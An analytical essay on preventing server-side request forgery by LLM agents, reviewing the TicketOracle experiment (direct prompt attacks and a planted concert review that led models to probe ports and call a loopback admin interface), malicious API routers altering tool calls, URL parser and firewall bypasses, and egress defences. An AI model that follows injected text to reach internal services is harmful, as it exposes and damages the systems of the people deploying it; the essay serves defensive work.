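All seven models were tested with the same application, tool and network. All 40 direct attacks on Llama 3.3 70B succeeded, but none succeeded against GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.6. Across the seven models, 143 of 280 direct attacks (51%) succeeded, but hardly any of the models had a success rate close to that average.

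A model's resistance also depended on what the request did. No port probe worked against Gemini 3 Pro Preview, but the model carried out the state change in all ten trials. GPT-oss 120B never leaked the user records but made the state change every time. A developer who tried only one kind of attack could have wrongly concluded that either model was safe.

The hardened prompt stopped every direct attack on every model, but the indirect attack on Llama succeeded ten times out of ten. The planted review claimed that the administrative address was now on the allowlist. Llama had no way to check this, because the real allowlist and the false update both reached it as text. With an allowlist in code, the review could still have persuaded the model to make the call, but it couldn't have changed the list that the code used.

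Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian conclude that hardening amplified the indirect attack on Llama, whose score rose from six to ten. But they also changed the attack for the hardened version by adding the false update to the review, so the new prompt, the new review or both could explain the increase.

### What ten trials can establish

An attack that works one time in four can still score zero in ten attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of ten failures is (1 − *p*)¹⁰, which is 5% when *p* is about 0.26.

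The trials were also not independent, because the researchers ran all ten in a single conversation and the application sends the earlier messages to the model each time. Claude Opus 4.6 received the same port-probing request repeatedly, and its refusals shrank from long explanations to almost single words. A model may be more likely to repeat what it did earlier in a conversation, whether it refused or complied. Ten separate conversations would have given better estimates.

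Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian counted an attack as successful only if the model requested the URL and repeated the result in its reply, except in the blind scenario, where they checked a server log. That is a sensible measure of what the attacker learns, but if a model deleted a record and didn't mention it, the trial would count as a failure. A scanner has to stop the request whether or not the model reports the result, so the scores are a lower limit on the number of calls it would have had to catch.

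The researchers also did not tune their prompts against the newer models, because they were studying tools, not ways around safety training. The zeros for GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 therefore apply to fairly simple attacks on the versions that OpenRouter served that month.

### What a scanner would have done in TicketOracle

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian reviewed the validators offered by Guardrails AI and found that they did not directly apply to most of the attacks they describe, but they did not test an output scanner. The following is an inference from the URLs they published, not a measured result.

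The attack URLs that they quote name 127.0.0.1 directly, with port 22 for the port probe and port 8000 for the administrative interface. The application's legitimate data is at 192.168.10.74 on port 5000. A scanner that read the tool's URL argument would have reached these verdicts:

| Rule | 127.0.0.1, port 8000 (attack) | 192.168.10.74, port 5000 (legitimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Reject loopback addresses | Blocks | Passes |
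| Reject loopback and private addresses | Blocks | Blocks |
| Allow only ports 80 and 443 | Blocks | Blocks |
| Block the usual database ports | Passes | Passes |
| Allow only 192.168.10.74 on port 5000 | Blocks | Passes |

A simple loopback rule would have worked well here, with the same result for Llama as for Claude Opus 4.6, because it depends on the address and not on the model's judgment. The researchers quote no URL for the blind scenario, but the interface that can delete users listens only on loopback, so the rule would presumably have caught those requests too.

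The stricter rule against all private addresses would have broken the application, since every question about a concert leads to a request to 192.168.10.74. In the indirect attack, the model first calls that private address to read the reviews, then calls the loopback address named in the planted review. The stricter rule would have stopped this attack, but only because it blocks the first call, which also keeps the model from reading genuine reviews.

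A rule against unusual ports can't separate the two services because both use unusual ports. A rule that permits only port 5000 could, but whoever writes it would have to know that the concert data is there, and then it makes more sense to allow the exact address and port together. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian go further and recommend building the URL in code from a validated event identifier.

The loopback rule's apparent success covers only undisguised addresses. TicketOracle had no address check, so an attacker had no reason to use an unusual spelling, a redirect or a host name that resolves to 127.0.0.1. The experiment also provides little evidence about false positives, because it included only one legitimate service on one small network, whereas a coding agent might open dozens of local addresses in a day.

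The researchers have released TicketOracle's code, so others could adapt it to test scanners directly. The test would need to record every tool call, including those in trials scored as failures, and mix the attacks with ordinary questions. It should also include harmless requests to loopback addresses; otherwise, a scanner that blocked every loopback URL would get a perfect score.

### How rarely web developers check addresses

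Missing address checks are also common in ordinary web applications. In *SSRF vs. Developers*, Wessels, Koch and colleagues (2024) searched PHP applications for places where a visitor's input reaches a function that makes a web request. They traced the flow of data through the source code automatically, then examined the results by hand. Almost all of the 237 flows they detected were vulnerable to SSRF, and only two applications handled these requests safely. The researchers conclude that developers are still unaware of the danger, because defences exist but hardly anyone uses them.

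According to a reader's published notes, *SSRF vs. Developers* covered 27,078 PHP projects. The study found only 237 flows, presumably because most projects never fetch a URL that a visitor supplies, or do so in ways the analysis could not trace. Where the researchers did find such a feature, the developer had almost never protected it, but this does not mean that nearly all PHP applications are vulnerable.

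This probably carries over to model output, though the study did not test it. A URL in a tool call reaches the same sort of fetching function as a URL from a web form. A developer who gives a model access to an application's existing download function can't assume that it already rejects internal addresses. The study counts missing defences and does not measure how many URLs a working defence lets through, so it doesn't show how well an installed scanner works.

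### How parsers disagree

A scanner with a complete list of internal addresses can still miss an internal URL if it parses the URL differently from the program that fetches it. *Equivocal URLs* (Reynolds, Bates and Bailey, 2022) compared widely used URL parsers and found that every one deviated from the standards in some way. The paper grouped thousands of differences into seven recurring pitfalls. In the worst cases, two programs given the same URL would contact different hosts.

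The researchers were looking for URLs that parsers interpret differently, so these thousands of differences are not a failure rate. A plain URL such as `http://127.0.0.1:8000/` contains little that parsers could interpret differently. Nobody appears to have measured how often models write ambiguous URLs, either by accident or because an attacker supplied them.

An experiment on a different kind of filter better shows how such disagreements affect a security check. In *WAFFLED*, Akhavani, Jabiyev and colleagues (2025) tested web application firewalls, which inspect requests to a website and block those containing known attacks. The researchers started with requests that every firewall would normally block. A program then altered the structure around each attack, such as the request's headers and separators, but left the attack unchanged. If an altered request got through, the firewall had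 misread it, because its rules already covered the attack.

The researchers sent 373,670 requests through five firewalls to applications built with popular web frameworks. They counted an altered request as a bypass only if the firewall let it through and the framework behind it could still read the attack. Without the second condition, more than half of the altered requests might have counted as bypasses, many of them too malformed for any application to use. After removing unnecessary alterations, the researchers had 1,207 unique bypasses. They name Amazon's firewall among the five affected in their abstract, but they list no bypass for it in their results and later cite its resistance as evidence that strict parsing works.

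The researchers generated unusual requests on purpose and removed duplicates from the count of bypasses (1,207) but not from the total (373,670), so dividing one by the other would not give a useful error rate. The experiment is good evidence that a parser can make correct rules fail, but not of how often that happens in normal traffic.

The bypasses concern the bodies of incoming requests, not URLs, but 557 of them are relevant to model output because they involved JSON, the format of most tool calls. A gateway that scans a tool call and an agent that runs it may use different JSON parsers. If the parsers read a malformed call differently, the gateway could check a different URL from the one the agent fetches. Akhavani and colleagues did not test agent software, so how often this happens is unknown.

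The researchers built a remedy for one of the three formats they tested. Their HTTP-Normalizer sits in front of the firewall and reads form submissions with a strict parser derived from the official standards. It rejects requests that break the rules and rewrites the rest from the parsed data, so the firewall and the application both receive a clean version. When tested on 63 requests that had bypassed a firewall, it rejected 55 and rewrote the other eight, which Cloudflare's firewall then blocked.

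Most of the protection came from rejecting bad input rather than repairing it, which supports refusing nonstandard IPv4 spellings outright. The eight rewritten requests support passing the canonical URL to the fetcher instead of the original.

It is harder to judge how often a strict normaliser would reject legitimate requests. The normaliser accepted valid form submissions from the test suites of three software projects, but those files are probably tidier than real traffic. The researchers acknowledge that firewall vendors may have to accept irregular requests for compatibility. Strictness is easier to apply in a scanner for tool calls, since the developer usually controls both the format of the call and the code that receives it.

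### How well filters catch altered tool calls

A tool call can also change after the model writes it. Many applications reach their models through a third-party router, which forwards requests to one of several providers and can read and alter everything that passes through it. In *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) tested 28 paid routers and 400 free ones. Nine inserted malicious code into the responses, two of them only under certain conditions. According to Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer*, one of these two behaved normally for the first 50 requests, so a short trial would not have exposed it.

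If a scanner checks a tool call at a gateway before an untrustworthy router handles it, the application may receive a different URL from the one the scanner approved. Checking the URL in the application, after the last router, avoids this problem.

Liu and colleagues evaluated three defences that run on the application's side. The first is a policy gate, which blocks shell commands that download from domains not on an allowlist or install packages not on a separate allowlist. The second is anomaly screening, which scores each tool call for suspicious features, such as risky shell patterns or unusually random text. The third is a log that helps with later investigations but blocks nothing.

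The blog post *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (2026) reports the full paper's detection rates. The policy gate blocked all 500 samples in which a router had replaced a command and all 500 in which a router had replaced a software package's name. It also blocked 1.0% of 1,000 harmless commands. All of these false positives were installers from mirror sites missing from the allowlist.

Anomaly screening did much worse. It flagged 89.0% of the replaced commands but only 50.0% of the replaced packages and 50.9% of the attacks that waited for a trigger. Its false positive rate was 6.7%. When the researchers limited false positives to 1%, it caught 43.5% of the replaced commands and almost none of the replaced packages.

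These figures come from artificial samples that the researchers' own scripts generated, and an attacker who knows the gate's rules can get around it. The samples contain commands that download or install malicious software, usually from public sites, so the 100% detection rate can't be used to estimate how often the gate would detect loopback URLs.

The reason the gate made few errors does apply to URL detection. A range test or an allowlist compares a tool call with a fixed rule, so when it blocks something harmless, the developer can find the missing entry and add it. In the anomaly test, suspicious appearance was a poor guide because a replaced package name can look much like the original. Scoring systems such as LLM Guard's malicious-URL classifier have the same difficulty with internal URLs.

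A second language model can also review each tool call. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) compared an allowlist with review by four different models, using 400 malicious samples across three programming tasks. The researchers called the reviewing models through official endpoints, so the untrusted router could alter the tool calls but not the reviews. Neither approach was robust enough, and the quality of the reviews varied greatly between models. The protection from TicketOracle's prompt-based allowlist also depended on which model applied it. A model reviewer might help with an ambiguous command, but a range test is a much better way to check whether an address is loopback.

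Better protection against dishonest routers would not solve SSRF. Liu and colleagues propose that model providers sign their responses so that an application can detect changes. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) describes a router that handles messages inside a hardware enclave, a part of a computer that the router's operator cannot read. Both designs are meant to deliver a tool call exactly as the model wrote it. In TicketOracle, the model wrote the loopback URL, so a signature would have been valid and the enclave would have delivered the attacker's request intact.

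## Legitimate internal URLs and false alarms

A scanner can correctly recognise a loopback address and still raise a false alarm, because the URL may point to a developer's own test server. Better parsing or a longer list of address ranges won't prevent this kind of error.

### Where harmless internal URLs come from

Coding assistants can produce internal URLs for legitimate reasons. An assistant that builds a web page may start a server on port 3000, request `http://localhost:3000/` to check that the page loads, and repeat the request after every change. Tutorials and configuration files contain similar URLs, but nothing requests them until a reader copies the text and runs it. Datadog's *hardcoded ip* rule, which warns programmers about IP addresses in Swift source code, flags a URL at 10.1.5.120 but allows 127.0.0.1 because developers use it locally.

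Some applications use a language model served on the user's own computer by a program such as Ollama, vLLM or LM Studio, often at a loopback address. The agent program OpenClaw also uses loopback connections between its components, for example to control a browser. OpenClaw's code makes these connections itself, so an output scanner does not detect them, but a ban on all loopback traffic would break them.

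Companies also build agents to use internal services. *Fetch Tool*, Docker's documentation for a page-reading tool in its agent software, includes a configuration for an agent that reads `docs.internal.example.com` and sends an access token with each request. Internal URLs are expected in this agent's output.

### Text that only resembles an address

The version number 10.4.2.1 is also a valid private IPv4 address. In *SonarQube Java false positive with IP addresses not be hardcoded*, Line (2018) complained that a code checker had flagged a version string as an address and flagged it again whenever the version changed. Someone on the mailing list advised him to keep marking the alerts as false positives.

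Red Hat's *WINDUP-808*, an issue report for a code analysis tool, describes a rule that already required four numbers from 0 to 255. The remaining false positives seemed to have "version" or "revision" on the same line, so the reporter proposed filtering on those words. 1c-syntax's *Using hardcode ip addresses in code (UsingHardcodeNetworkAddress)* documents a rule with a similar list of excluded words and a pattern that skips common version numbers, such as those starting with 1, 2, 3 or 11.

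A scanner for internal URLs doesn't need that pattern, because no loopback or private IPv4 address starts with those numbers. Its range test already excludes most version numbers. The exceptions are likely to be versions that start with 10 or 0, such as 0.9.2.1, which is in the "this network" block.

Excluding matches by keyword is riskier in model output than in a company's own source code. `http://10.0.0.5/version` contains "version" but may still lead to a real service, and an attacker who influences the output can add the word. Microsoft's *IP address* describes a less drastic use of context for detecting sensitive data in documents, in which a keyword within 300 characters of an address raises the confidence of the match. A scanner could use context this way to rank alerts about prose, but it doesn't need to for a tool's URL argument, where it can test the host alone.

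### Exceptions that developers built into their guards

Several SSRF guards let an operator permit internal addresses. PromptGate, a gateway that forwards requests to configured servers, has a list of allowed hosts. Its documentation, *SSRF Protection*, suggests using the list for containers that reach each other at addresses such as `http://api:8080`, and for internal services with a stable private address. tt_shared has a local mode for Ollama, vLLM and LM Studio. The Rust source file webfetch's *guard.rs* has an off switch for trusted internal use or tests, and Cisco lets developers permit `localhost` as a webhook destination during local development. OpenClaw's *Web fetch* documents a list of exact hosts and a much broader switch named `dangerouslyAllowPrivateNetwork`.

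These settings are good evidence that developers expected legitimate internal traffic. They don't show how common that traffic is, because none of the projects reports how many operators use the exceptions or how many requests depend on them.

The exceptions also differ greatly in size:

| Setting | What it permits |
|---|---|
| Cisco, localhost for webhooks | Loopback addresses only |
| OpenClaw, exact host list | The listed hosts |
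| PromptGate, allowed hosts | The listed hosts, whatever addresses they resolve to |
| Docker, private address switch | All non-public addresses, for one set of tools |
| tt_shared, local mode | Any `http` or `https` URL |
| webfetch, private address switch | Any URL |
| PromptGate, `*` as the list | Any URL |

A developer who turns on local mode in tt_shared to reach one model server also allows requests to the cloud metadata service, because the function returns before it checks any name or range. The switch in webfetch also removes the restriction to `http` and `https`. A later version of webfetch on docs.rs prints a warning when the switch is on, which should help an operator who left it on after a test.

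PromptGate doesn't look up listed hosts. Its documentation also recommends the list for saving the time of a DNS lookup on "known-good hosts". An operator who lists public websites for speed removes the address check from names that never needed an exception, and the gateway will still accept one of those names if it later resolves to an internal address.

### When a public website resolves to a reserved address

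Some of the clearest reports of wrongly blocked requests involve proxy programs such as Clash, Surge and Mihomo. In their "fake-IP" mode, the proxy answers a DNS lookup with a placeholder address from a reserved range. When an application connects to that address, the proxy finds the original name and forwards the traffic to the real website. Browsers and other applications work normally, but an SSRF guard blocks the request because the public name resolves to a reserved address.

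CoClaw, a community site about OpenClaw, describes users who couldn't log in to Google's model service because the guard blocked a host, often `oauth2.googleapis.com`, a public Google server. The guard applied its rule correctly, but the error looked like a problem with the user's Google account.

One of the ranges that fake-IP proxies use, 198.18.0.0/15, is reserved for testing the performance of network equipment. According to the GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-4rqq-w8v4-7p47* (2026), OpenClaw's guard let requests to this range and several others through until version 2026.2.22. Once the guard covered the range, it also blocked ordinary websites for people behind these proxies.

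The developers responded by adding exceptions. sunkinux's *fix(web-tools)* allowed the range for trusted endpoints, to prevent what the changelog calls "false SSRF blocks", and kept the strict policy for other requests. OpenClaw's *feat(web-fetch)* then added a setting that lets users allow the range for the page-fetching tool. It closes six issues, so the problem recurred, but some reports may be duplicates and nobody counted the affected users.

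A public name that resolves to 198.18.0.1 is suspicious on most networks but normal behind a fake-IP proxy, so no fixed list can suit both. The operator knows which case applies and can permit that one address range.

OpenClaw has a similar setting for proxies that take placeholder addresses from the IPv6 unique local block. That exception is more dangerous because real internal machines use the same block. OpenClaw advises operators to enable either exception only if the proxy owns the placeholder addresses and enforces its own rules on destinations. The guard in webfetch also rejects 198.18.0.0/15 but has no exception for it, so a user whose proxy takes placeholders from that range would have to turn off every check.

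This false alarm comes from looking up `oauth2.googleapis.com` on the fetcher's machine, which is also how a guard finds internal addresses behind split DNS. A scanner that reads only text would not raise the alarm, because the name looks public.

A failed lookup can cause false alarms too. chengpeng-wang (2026) proposed a guard for PicoClaw, another agent program, that blocked any host it couldn't resolve. An automated review by Claude Code pointed out that a temporary DNS failure would then block users from all websites, and suggested treating a failed lookup differently from a private address. A developer can block both but return separate error messages, as PromptGate does, so that an operator can tell a DNS outage from an attempted attack.

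### Why a perfect detector can be wrong most of the time

The usefulness of an alert depends on how common harmful URLs are and how well the scanner recognises addresses. The following numbers are invented to show the arithmetic.

Suppose a company's models produce 100,000 outputs. Of these, 2,000 contain a loopback URL, and five of the 2,000 are harmful tool calls. The scanner recognises loopback addresses perfectly, so it flags all 2,000 outputs and catches all five attacks. The share of its alerts that are harmful is

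5 ÷ 2,000 = 0.25%

For each real attack, a reviewer has to read 399 harmless alerts. At two minutes per alert, the whole pile takes about 67 hours.

Now suppose that only 50 of the loopback URLs are in tool calls, including the same five harmful ones. The other 1,950 are in explanations, tutorials and code samples that no program will run. A scanner that checks only tool calls raises 50 alerts:

| | All outputs | Tool calls only |
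|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 2,000 | 50 |
| Harmful | 5 | 5 |
| Harmless | 1,995 | 45 |
| Share of alerts that are harmful | 0.25% | 10% |
| Review time at two minutes each | 67 hours | 1 hour 40 minutes |

The address test is the same in both columns. The improvement comes entirely from leaving out text that could not cause a request.

The scanner's false positive rate would hide the problem because it sounds low. In the first case, the scanner flags 1,995 of 99,995 harmless outputs, or about 2%. Anyone evaluating a scanner therefore needs to know what share of the outputs it flags in their own traffic are harmful. A test set with equal numbers of attacks and harmless URLs can't be used to estimate that share.

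### Ways to tune a scanner

The arithmetic favours scanning only what software will execute, but finding all of it is difficult. Tool arguments are the easiest to find, but a chat interface may load images automatically, and an agent may run code that it wrote several steps earlier. If one of the five harmful URLs were in an image tag instead of a tool call, a scanner limited to tool calls would miss it. The developer has to list every route from the model's output to a network request and update the list when the application changes.

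Permitting exact host and port pairs removes many of the remaining alerts. Suppose that 40 of the 45 harmless calls in the example go to a test server at `127.0.0.1:3000`. If the company permits that pair and none of the attacks use it, the scanner raises ten alerts, half of them for attacks. However, the scanner would miss an attack on the permitted server.

These pairs need updating, because a test server may start on port 3001 when 3000 is busy. The program that starts the server could add the actual port to the list and remove it when the server stops.

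Without upkeep, exceptions tend to grow. A developer who is tired of adding internal services one at a time can permit a whole range, as Docker's sample configuration does with 10.0.0.0/8. Docker nevertheless advises operators to permit only the specific hosts or ranges an agent needs. An expiry date on each exception would force someone to decide whether the agent still needs it.

Allowing all private addresses and then blocking the dangerous ones is a poor substitute for an allowlist. Docker's software supports this arrangement, but its blocklist compares only the text of the host, without looking up names or converting every spelling of an IPv4 address. A host name that resolves to the metadata service would therefore get past an entry for 169.254.169.254, whereas an allowlist would reject that name unless it was listed.

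Setting a separate policy for each tool keeps one tool's exception from applying to the others. In Docker's software, each set of tools has its own setting for access to private addresses. A web reader can keep the default block while a separate tool reads the company's internal documentation. The company then has several policies to maintain, and an attacker may be able to get the model to use the more privileged tool. That tool should therefore permit only the internal hosts it needs.

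Tool policies also depend on the code applying the right one to each URL. The trusted policy in sunkinux's change permits private addresses as well as the benchmark range, which is reasonable for an endpoint the operator chose. If a later change applied that policy to URLs from the model, they would be allowed to reach the same addresses.

Operators can also log alerts for a few weeks before they block anything. The log shows which internal hosts and ports the agent normally uses, so the first allowlist blocks fewer legitimate requests. But the scanner stops nothing during this period, so all five harmful requests in the example would go out. Someone also has to check the log before turning it into an allowlist, since it could include an attacker's target. It is safer to block the metadata service from the first day and only log requests to loopback and private addresses that the agent might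 legitimately need.

Asking the user works best when the user knows something that the scanner doesn't, such as whether they have just started a server on port 3000. The prompt, unlike Aider's, should state the kind of address as well as the host and port. Even a clear prompt loses its value if it appears too often. With 50 loopback calls in the example, nine out of ten prompts would concern harmless requests, and a user who has approved several test requests in a row may approve the next one without reading it, a problem known as approval fatigue.

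An "always allow" button reduces the number of prompts, but it also turns a hurried click into a lasting exception. If the software offers this button, it should save only the exact host and port the user saw and delete the exception when the session ends.

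## Gateway scanning compared with network egress control

A company can enforce a rule about internal addresses at the gateway that reads the model's output, in the fetcher that makes the request, or in the network that carries it. Controls at the gateway can inspect the whole conversation but not the connection, and the reverse is true of controls in the network.

DefenseClaw, Cisco's security software for AI agents, separates the two kinds of check. According to Cisco's *Firewall overview*, its guardrail inspects text sent to and from the model, while its firewall policy considers only the target type, destination, port and protocol. A request to `127.0.0.1:8000` gives the firewall policy the same information whether a developer or a planted concert review prompted it. The guardrail inspects text that might distinguish the two cases, but it can't determine which address a host name will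 lead to.

### At the gateway

The gateway acts before the application runs a tool call. It receives the whole prompt, including any web page the model has read, so it can apply rules that depend on context. Cisco's *Block webhook.site exfil* gives the example of public sites that collect whatever anyone sends them. The firewall blocks the sites' domains, and the guardrail looks for responses that contain both a secret and one of those domains. The firewall couldn't apply the guardrail's rule because it never receives the response.

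A gateway could also use context for internal URLs. If a loopback URL appears in a web page the model has just read but nowhere in the user's instructions, the alert deserves more attention. This could only help rank alerts, because an attacker who can type into the chat can supply the URL directly, as in TicketOracle's direct scenarios.

A gateway is also fairly easy to deploy, because a platform team can run one gateway for many applications under one policy. However, the gateway covers only the applications that send their model traffic through it.

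A gateway misses redirects, DNS rebinding and requests from scripts that the model wrote, because these happen after it scans the output. To cover part of this gap, DefenseClaw adds a TypeScript interceptor. Cisco's *Events and streaming* says that it reports requests which the gateway's proxy "did not directly see". The interceptor presumably can't report requests from a Python script that the agent starts as a separate program.

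DefenseClaw's gateway checks the destination of some requests that it forwards. When an application asks it to pass a model request to an unknown provider, it blocks numeric loopback, private and link-local addresses but deliberately allows host names. Cisco also warns that DefenseClaw has no firewall-wide DNS pinning, the practice of connecting only to an address that has passed a check.

### A sound check in the fetcher

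The fetcher acts immediately before the connection, when the address is available. A sound check has six steps:

1. Parse the URL once and keep the result for all later steps. Reject schemes other than `http` and `https`, and reject nonstandard spellings of numeric addresses.
2. Apply every rule that doesn't need a lookup, such as the allowlist, the reserved names and the range test for address literals.
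3. Look up the host name and collect all of its IPv4 and IPv6 addresses.
4. Test every address, and refuse the request if any of them is in a forbidden range.
5. Connect to one of the tested addresses without looking up the name again.
6. If the server returns a redirect, take the new URL back to step 1. Stop after a fixed number of redirects.

The rules in step 2 run before the DNS lookup because the lookup itself sends information out. The host name in the query can reach a DNS server that the domain's owner controls, so a secret hidden in the name would leak even if the fetcher then refused to connect. *Pipelock* (Waldrep, 2026), the documentation for an open-source agent firewall, describes this order. The firewall searches the URL for passwords and keys before it checks whether the resolved addresses fall in internal ranges.

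Step 4 checks every address because a host name can have several, and an HTTP client may use any of them. Suppose `files.example.net` resolves to 203.0.113.20 (standing in for a public address) and 10.0.0.5. A check that tested only the first would approve the name, but the client might try the second if the first doesn't respond. Refusing the whole request rarely blocks a legitimate website, since a public site has no good reason to publish a private address as well.

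In step 5, the fetcher connects to the tested address but keeps the original host name in the request and in the certificate check, rather than replacing the name in the URL with a number. The request needs the name because many websites share an address, and the server uses the name to select the right site. The certificate check needs it because an `https` certificate is normally issued for a name.

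### How AI SDK divides the work

Vercel's AI SDK toolkit performs steps 1, 2 and 6 by default for URLs in a model provider's response. Steps 3 to 5 require an optional package, `guarded-fetch`. The package by itself returns an error for any redirect that the client would follow automatically, so the developer has to combine it with the toolkit's own download functions, which read each redirect, check it and make a new request.

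Besides protecting against internal addresses, these functions refuse a redirect from `https` to `http` before contacting the insecure destination. When a redirect leads to a different origin, they drop all the caller's headers except the one that identifies the client software, so an attacker who controls the redirect can't collect the application's access token.

The guarded transport queries DNS directly. It doesn't use the machine's hosts file or its DNS search domains, the endings that an office network adds to short names, so a one-word name such as `payroll` would probably not resolve. If an application needs a private service, the developer can list its exact scheme, host and port as trusted, and the transport then uses the machine's normal resolver. The exception doesn't cover other ports or redirects.

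The main limitation is coverage. AI SDK supports this transport only on Node.js 20.19 or later, not on other JavaScript runtimes such as Bun and Deno. Developers also have to configure it separately wherever the application downloads something. Provider requests and AI SDK's own file downloads have separate settings, and neither covers a custom tool with its own HTTP code. Replacing the global fetch function isn't a safe shortcut, because it would block private addresses and automatic redirects for every library in the process.

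A few AI SDK features raise an error if the developer forgets a setting. When an application on a server looks up how to log in to an MCP server, the toolkit blocks untrusted hosts unless the developer explicitly supplies a transport that checks DNS results. Two experimental functions also refuse remote file URLs in one of their inputs until the developer supplies a download function. In ordinary text generation, however, downloads still work without the setting but have no DNS protection, so the omission may go unnoticed.

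No setting in the toolkit covers a script that the agent runs in another process. The fetcher's check also fails if outgoing requests pass through a proxy that looks up the hostname again, because the proxy may connect to a different address from the one the fetcher tested. In that setup, the proxy has to do both the lookup and the test.

### Putting the check in a proxy

Permit.io's *Security* describes a proxy for agents, offered by the access-control software company, that denies every request unless a rule permits it. The proxy rejects internal address literals, including those in unusual spellings, and names ending in `.local`, `.internal` or `.cluster.local`. It looks up a name only after a rule has authorised the request. It then tests every returned address, rejects the connection if any is internal, and otherwise pins the connection to a tested address.

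An egress proxy is similar to the fetcher check above, but it works for programs in any language. An operator can maintain one proxy instead of a separate transport for each application. The proxy also stores the passwords and keys for outside services and adds them to permitted requests, so the agent never holds them.

Programs usually get a proxy's address from a setting such as `HTTP_PROXY`, which they can ignore. Unless other routes to the internet are blocked, the proxy therefore covers only programs that use the setting. Permit.io states that its proxy does not govern an agent that connects directly to an IP address, and it advises operators to block every other route.

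### GitHub's agent firewall

GitHub's open-source firewall for AI agents forces web traffic through a proxy. It runs the agent in a Docker container on an automated build machine. GitHub's *Security Architecture* explains how three sets of rules handle a request to `https://api.github.com/`:

1. Rules inside the agent's container intercept traffic to ports 80 and 443 and send it to a Squid proxy in another container. This works even if the program ignores its proxy settings.
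2. Squid reads the domain name. It checks a blocklist first and an allowlist second, and it refuses any domain that is on neither.
3. Rules on the host machine let Squid's own traffic out. From other containers on this network, they permit only connections to Squid and DNS queries to chosen servers, and they drop everything else.

These rules act on connections, so they apply no matter who wrote the URL or when. If a model-written script tries to contact a Redis database at 10.0.0.5 on port 6379, the host rules block it. If the script requests the metadata address on port 80, the request goes to Squid, which refuses it unless that address is on the allowlist. The rules also cover child processes and containers that the agent starts.

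GitHub designed the firewall to stop traffic when part of it fails. If Squid crashes, connections time out. If the rules inside the container are missing, traffic goes directly to the host rules, which drop it. Someone with administrator rights on the host could remove those rules and let traffic out, but GitHub accepts this risk because such a person could already read the machine's secrets.

As documented, the domain allowlist would not stop a request if a permitted name resolved to an internal address. Squid checks the name, but the documentation describes no test of the address it resolves to, and the host rules don't restrict Squid's own connections. Operators can add an address rule to block these requests. Nous Research's *Egress credential-injection proxy (iron-proxy)* describes a proxy with such a rule, which refuses internal ranges whatever the allowlist contains.

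Operators can also isolate the agent so that its network traffic can leave only through a proxy. Pipelock can generate a two-container configuration in which the agent's container can reach only the proxy's container. The proxy has internet access but none of the agent's passwords or keys. Waldrep reports that scanning a URL takes about 25 microseconds, which is negligible compared with the delay from a gateway that holds back a response until the model has finished.

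NVIDIA's NemoClaw combines a policy gateway with a similarly isolated container. NVIDIA (2026) claims that both layers must fail before an unauthorised connection can succeed. This is true when a program tries to bypass the gateway, but if an operator mistakenly permits an internal address in the gateway's policy, the request can leave through the approved exit even though the isolation is working.

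Egress control requires authority over the machine. GitHub's *Agentic Workflow Firewall* lists Linux, Docker and administrator rights as requirements, which an application developer may not have. Copilot cloud agent, GitHub's hosted coding agent, comes with a firewall already installed. GitHub's *Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent* (2026) announced that, from April 2026, organisation administrators could control this firewall across all their repositories. By default, it is still configured separately for each repository.

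Copilot's firewall covers less than GitHub's open-source one. GitHub says the Copilot firewall applies only to processes the agent starts through its Bash tool, which runs shell commands. It doesn't cover MCP servers, so a page-fetching tool that runs as an MCP server needs its own address check. When the firewall blocks a request, Copilot adds a warning to the pull request (the proposed code change) that shows the blocked address and the command that tried to reach it. This gives reviewers some of the context that a network log normally lacks.

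### Loopback traffic and firewalls

A perimeter firewall sits between a company's network and the internet, so it never receives loopback traffic. It may not receive requests to private addresses either. For example, if the fetcher and a payroll server are on the same office network, traffic between them normally doesn't pass through the firewall.

Firewall rules on the host can block loopback connections, but they often permit them all. The DefenseClaw component in Cisco's *Rule compiler* produces rules for iptables, a Linux firewall tool, and puts the loopback rule before the operator's own rules. iptables applies the first rule that accepts or drops a connection, so if the loopback rule accepts everything, as is usual, a later rule blocking `127.0.0.1:8000` has no effect. GitHub's open-source firewall also permits loopback connections, because MCP servers may run on the same machine as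 the agent.

Blocking all loopback traffic would break many programs, so a host rule should apply only to the fetcher. On Linux, an operator can run the fetcher under its own user account and block that account from all loopback ports except the approved ones. TicketOracle would need a small redesign first, since its fetching tool runs as part of the application.

On Linux, a separate network namespace gives the fetcher its own network interfaces and routes, including its own loopback interface. A container normally has its own namespace. If TicketOracle's tool ran in such a container, `http://127.0.0.1:8000/` would lead back to that container, where no administrative interface is listening. The tool would need permission to reach the concert data at 192.168.10.74 on port 5000, but nothing else on the server.

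This protection depends on how the operator starts the container. A container that shares a network namespace with the host or another container also shares the loopback services in that namespace. A separate namespace doesn't protect a service that listens on the host's private address as well as on loopback.

Authentication on the local service works even when every address check fails. TicketOracle's attacker succeeded because the administrative interface accepted any request from its own machine. If the interface had required a password that the fetching tool didn't have, it would have refused the request. The owner of each local service has to add this protection, and the fetching tool must not attach the password automatically.

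### Metadata services with their own protection

Cloud providers have added similar requirements to their metadata services. A metadata service can't rely on a perimeter firewall, since it answers requests from the virtual machine itself. The three largest providers therefore offer versions that need more than the right URL:

| Provider | What the request must contain |
|---|---|
| Amazon (IMDSv2) | A secret token, which the program first obtains with a PUT request |
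| Microsoft Azure | The header `Metadata: true`, and no `X-Forwarded-For` header |
| Google Cloud | The header `Metadata-Flavor: Google` |

A tool like TicketOracle's, which accepts a URL and sends an ordinary GET request, meets none of these requirements, so the metadata service would refuse its request even if an attacker got the model to write the metadata address. Google Cloud's *View and query VM metadata* explains that the header shows the sender meant to request metadata. Proxies commonly add the `X-Forwarded-For` header in Azure's rule, so Microsoft's *Azure Instance Metadata Service* treats it as a sign that someone has redirected the request through a proxy.

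A fixed header gives weaker protection than Amazon's token. AWS's *Add defense in depth against open firewalls, reverse proxies, and SSRF vulnerabilities* reports that many SSRF flaws let attackers set headers as well as the URL. To get past IMDSv2, an attacker must make the server send a PUT request, read the token in the response and put it in a second request. AWS found that this requirement stops the vast majority of SSRF vulnerabilities, but it published no figures.

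That finding concerns conventional web applications. A coding agent that can run commands can send a PUT request and copy the token, just as any legitimate program on the machine does. The protection works well for a tool whose only argument is a URL, less well for one that also accepts a method and headers, and hardly at all for a shell. AI SDK's download code removes the headers that metadata services require, among others, so a URL tool that uses it remains well protected.

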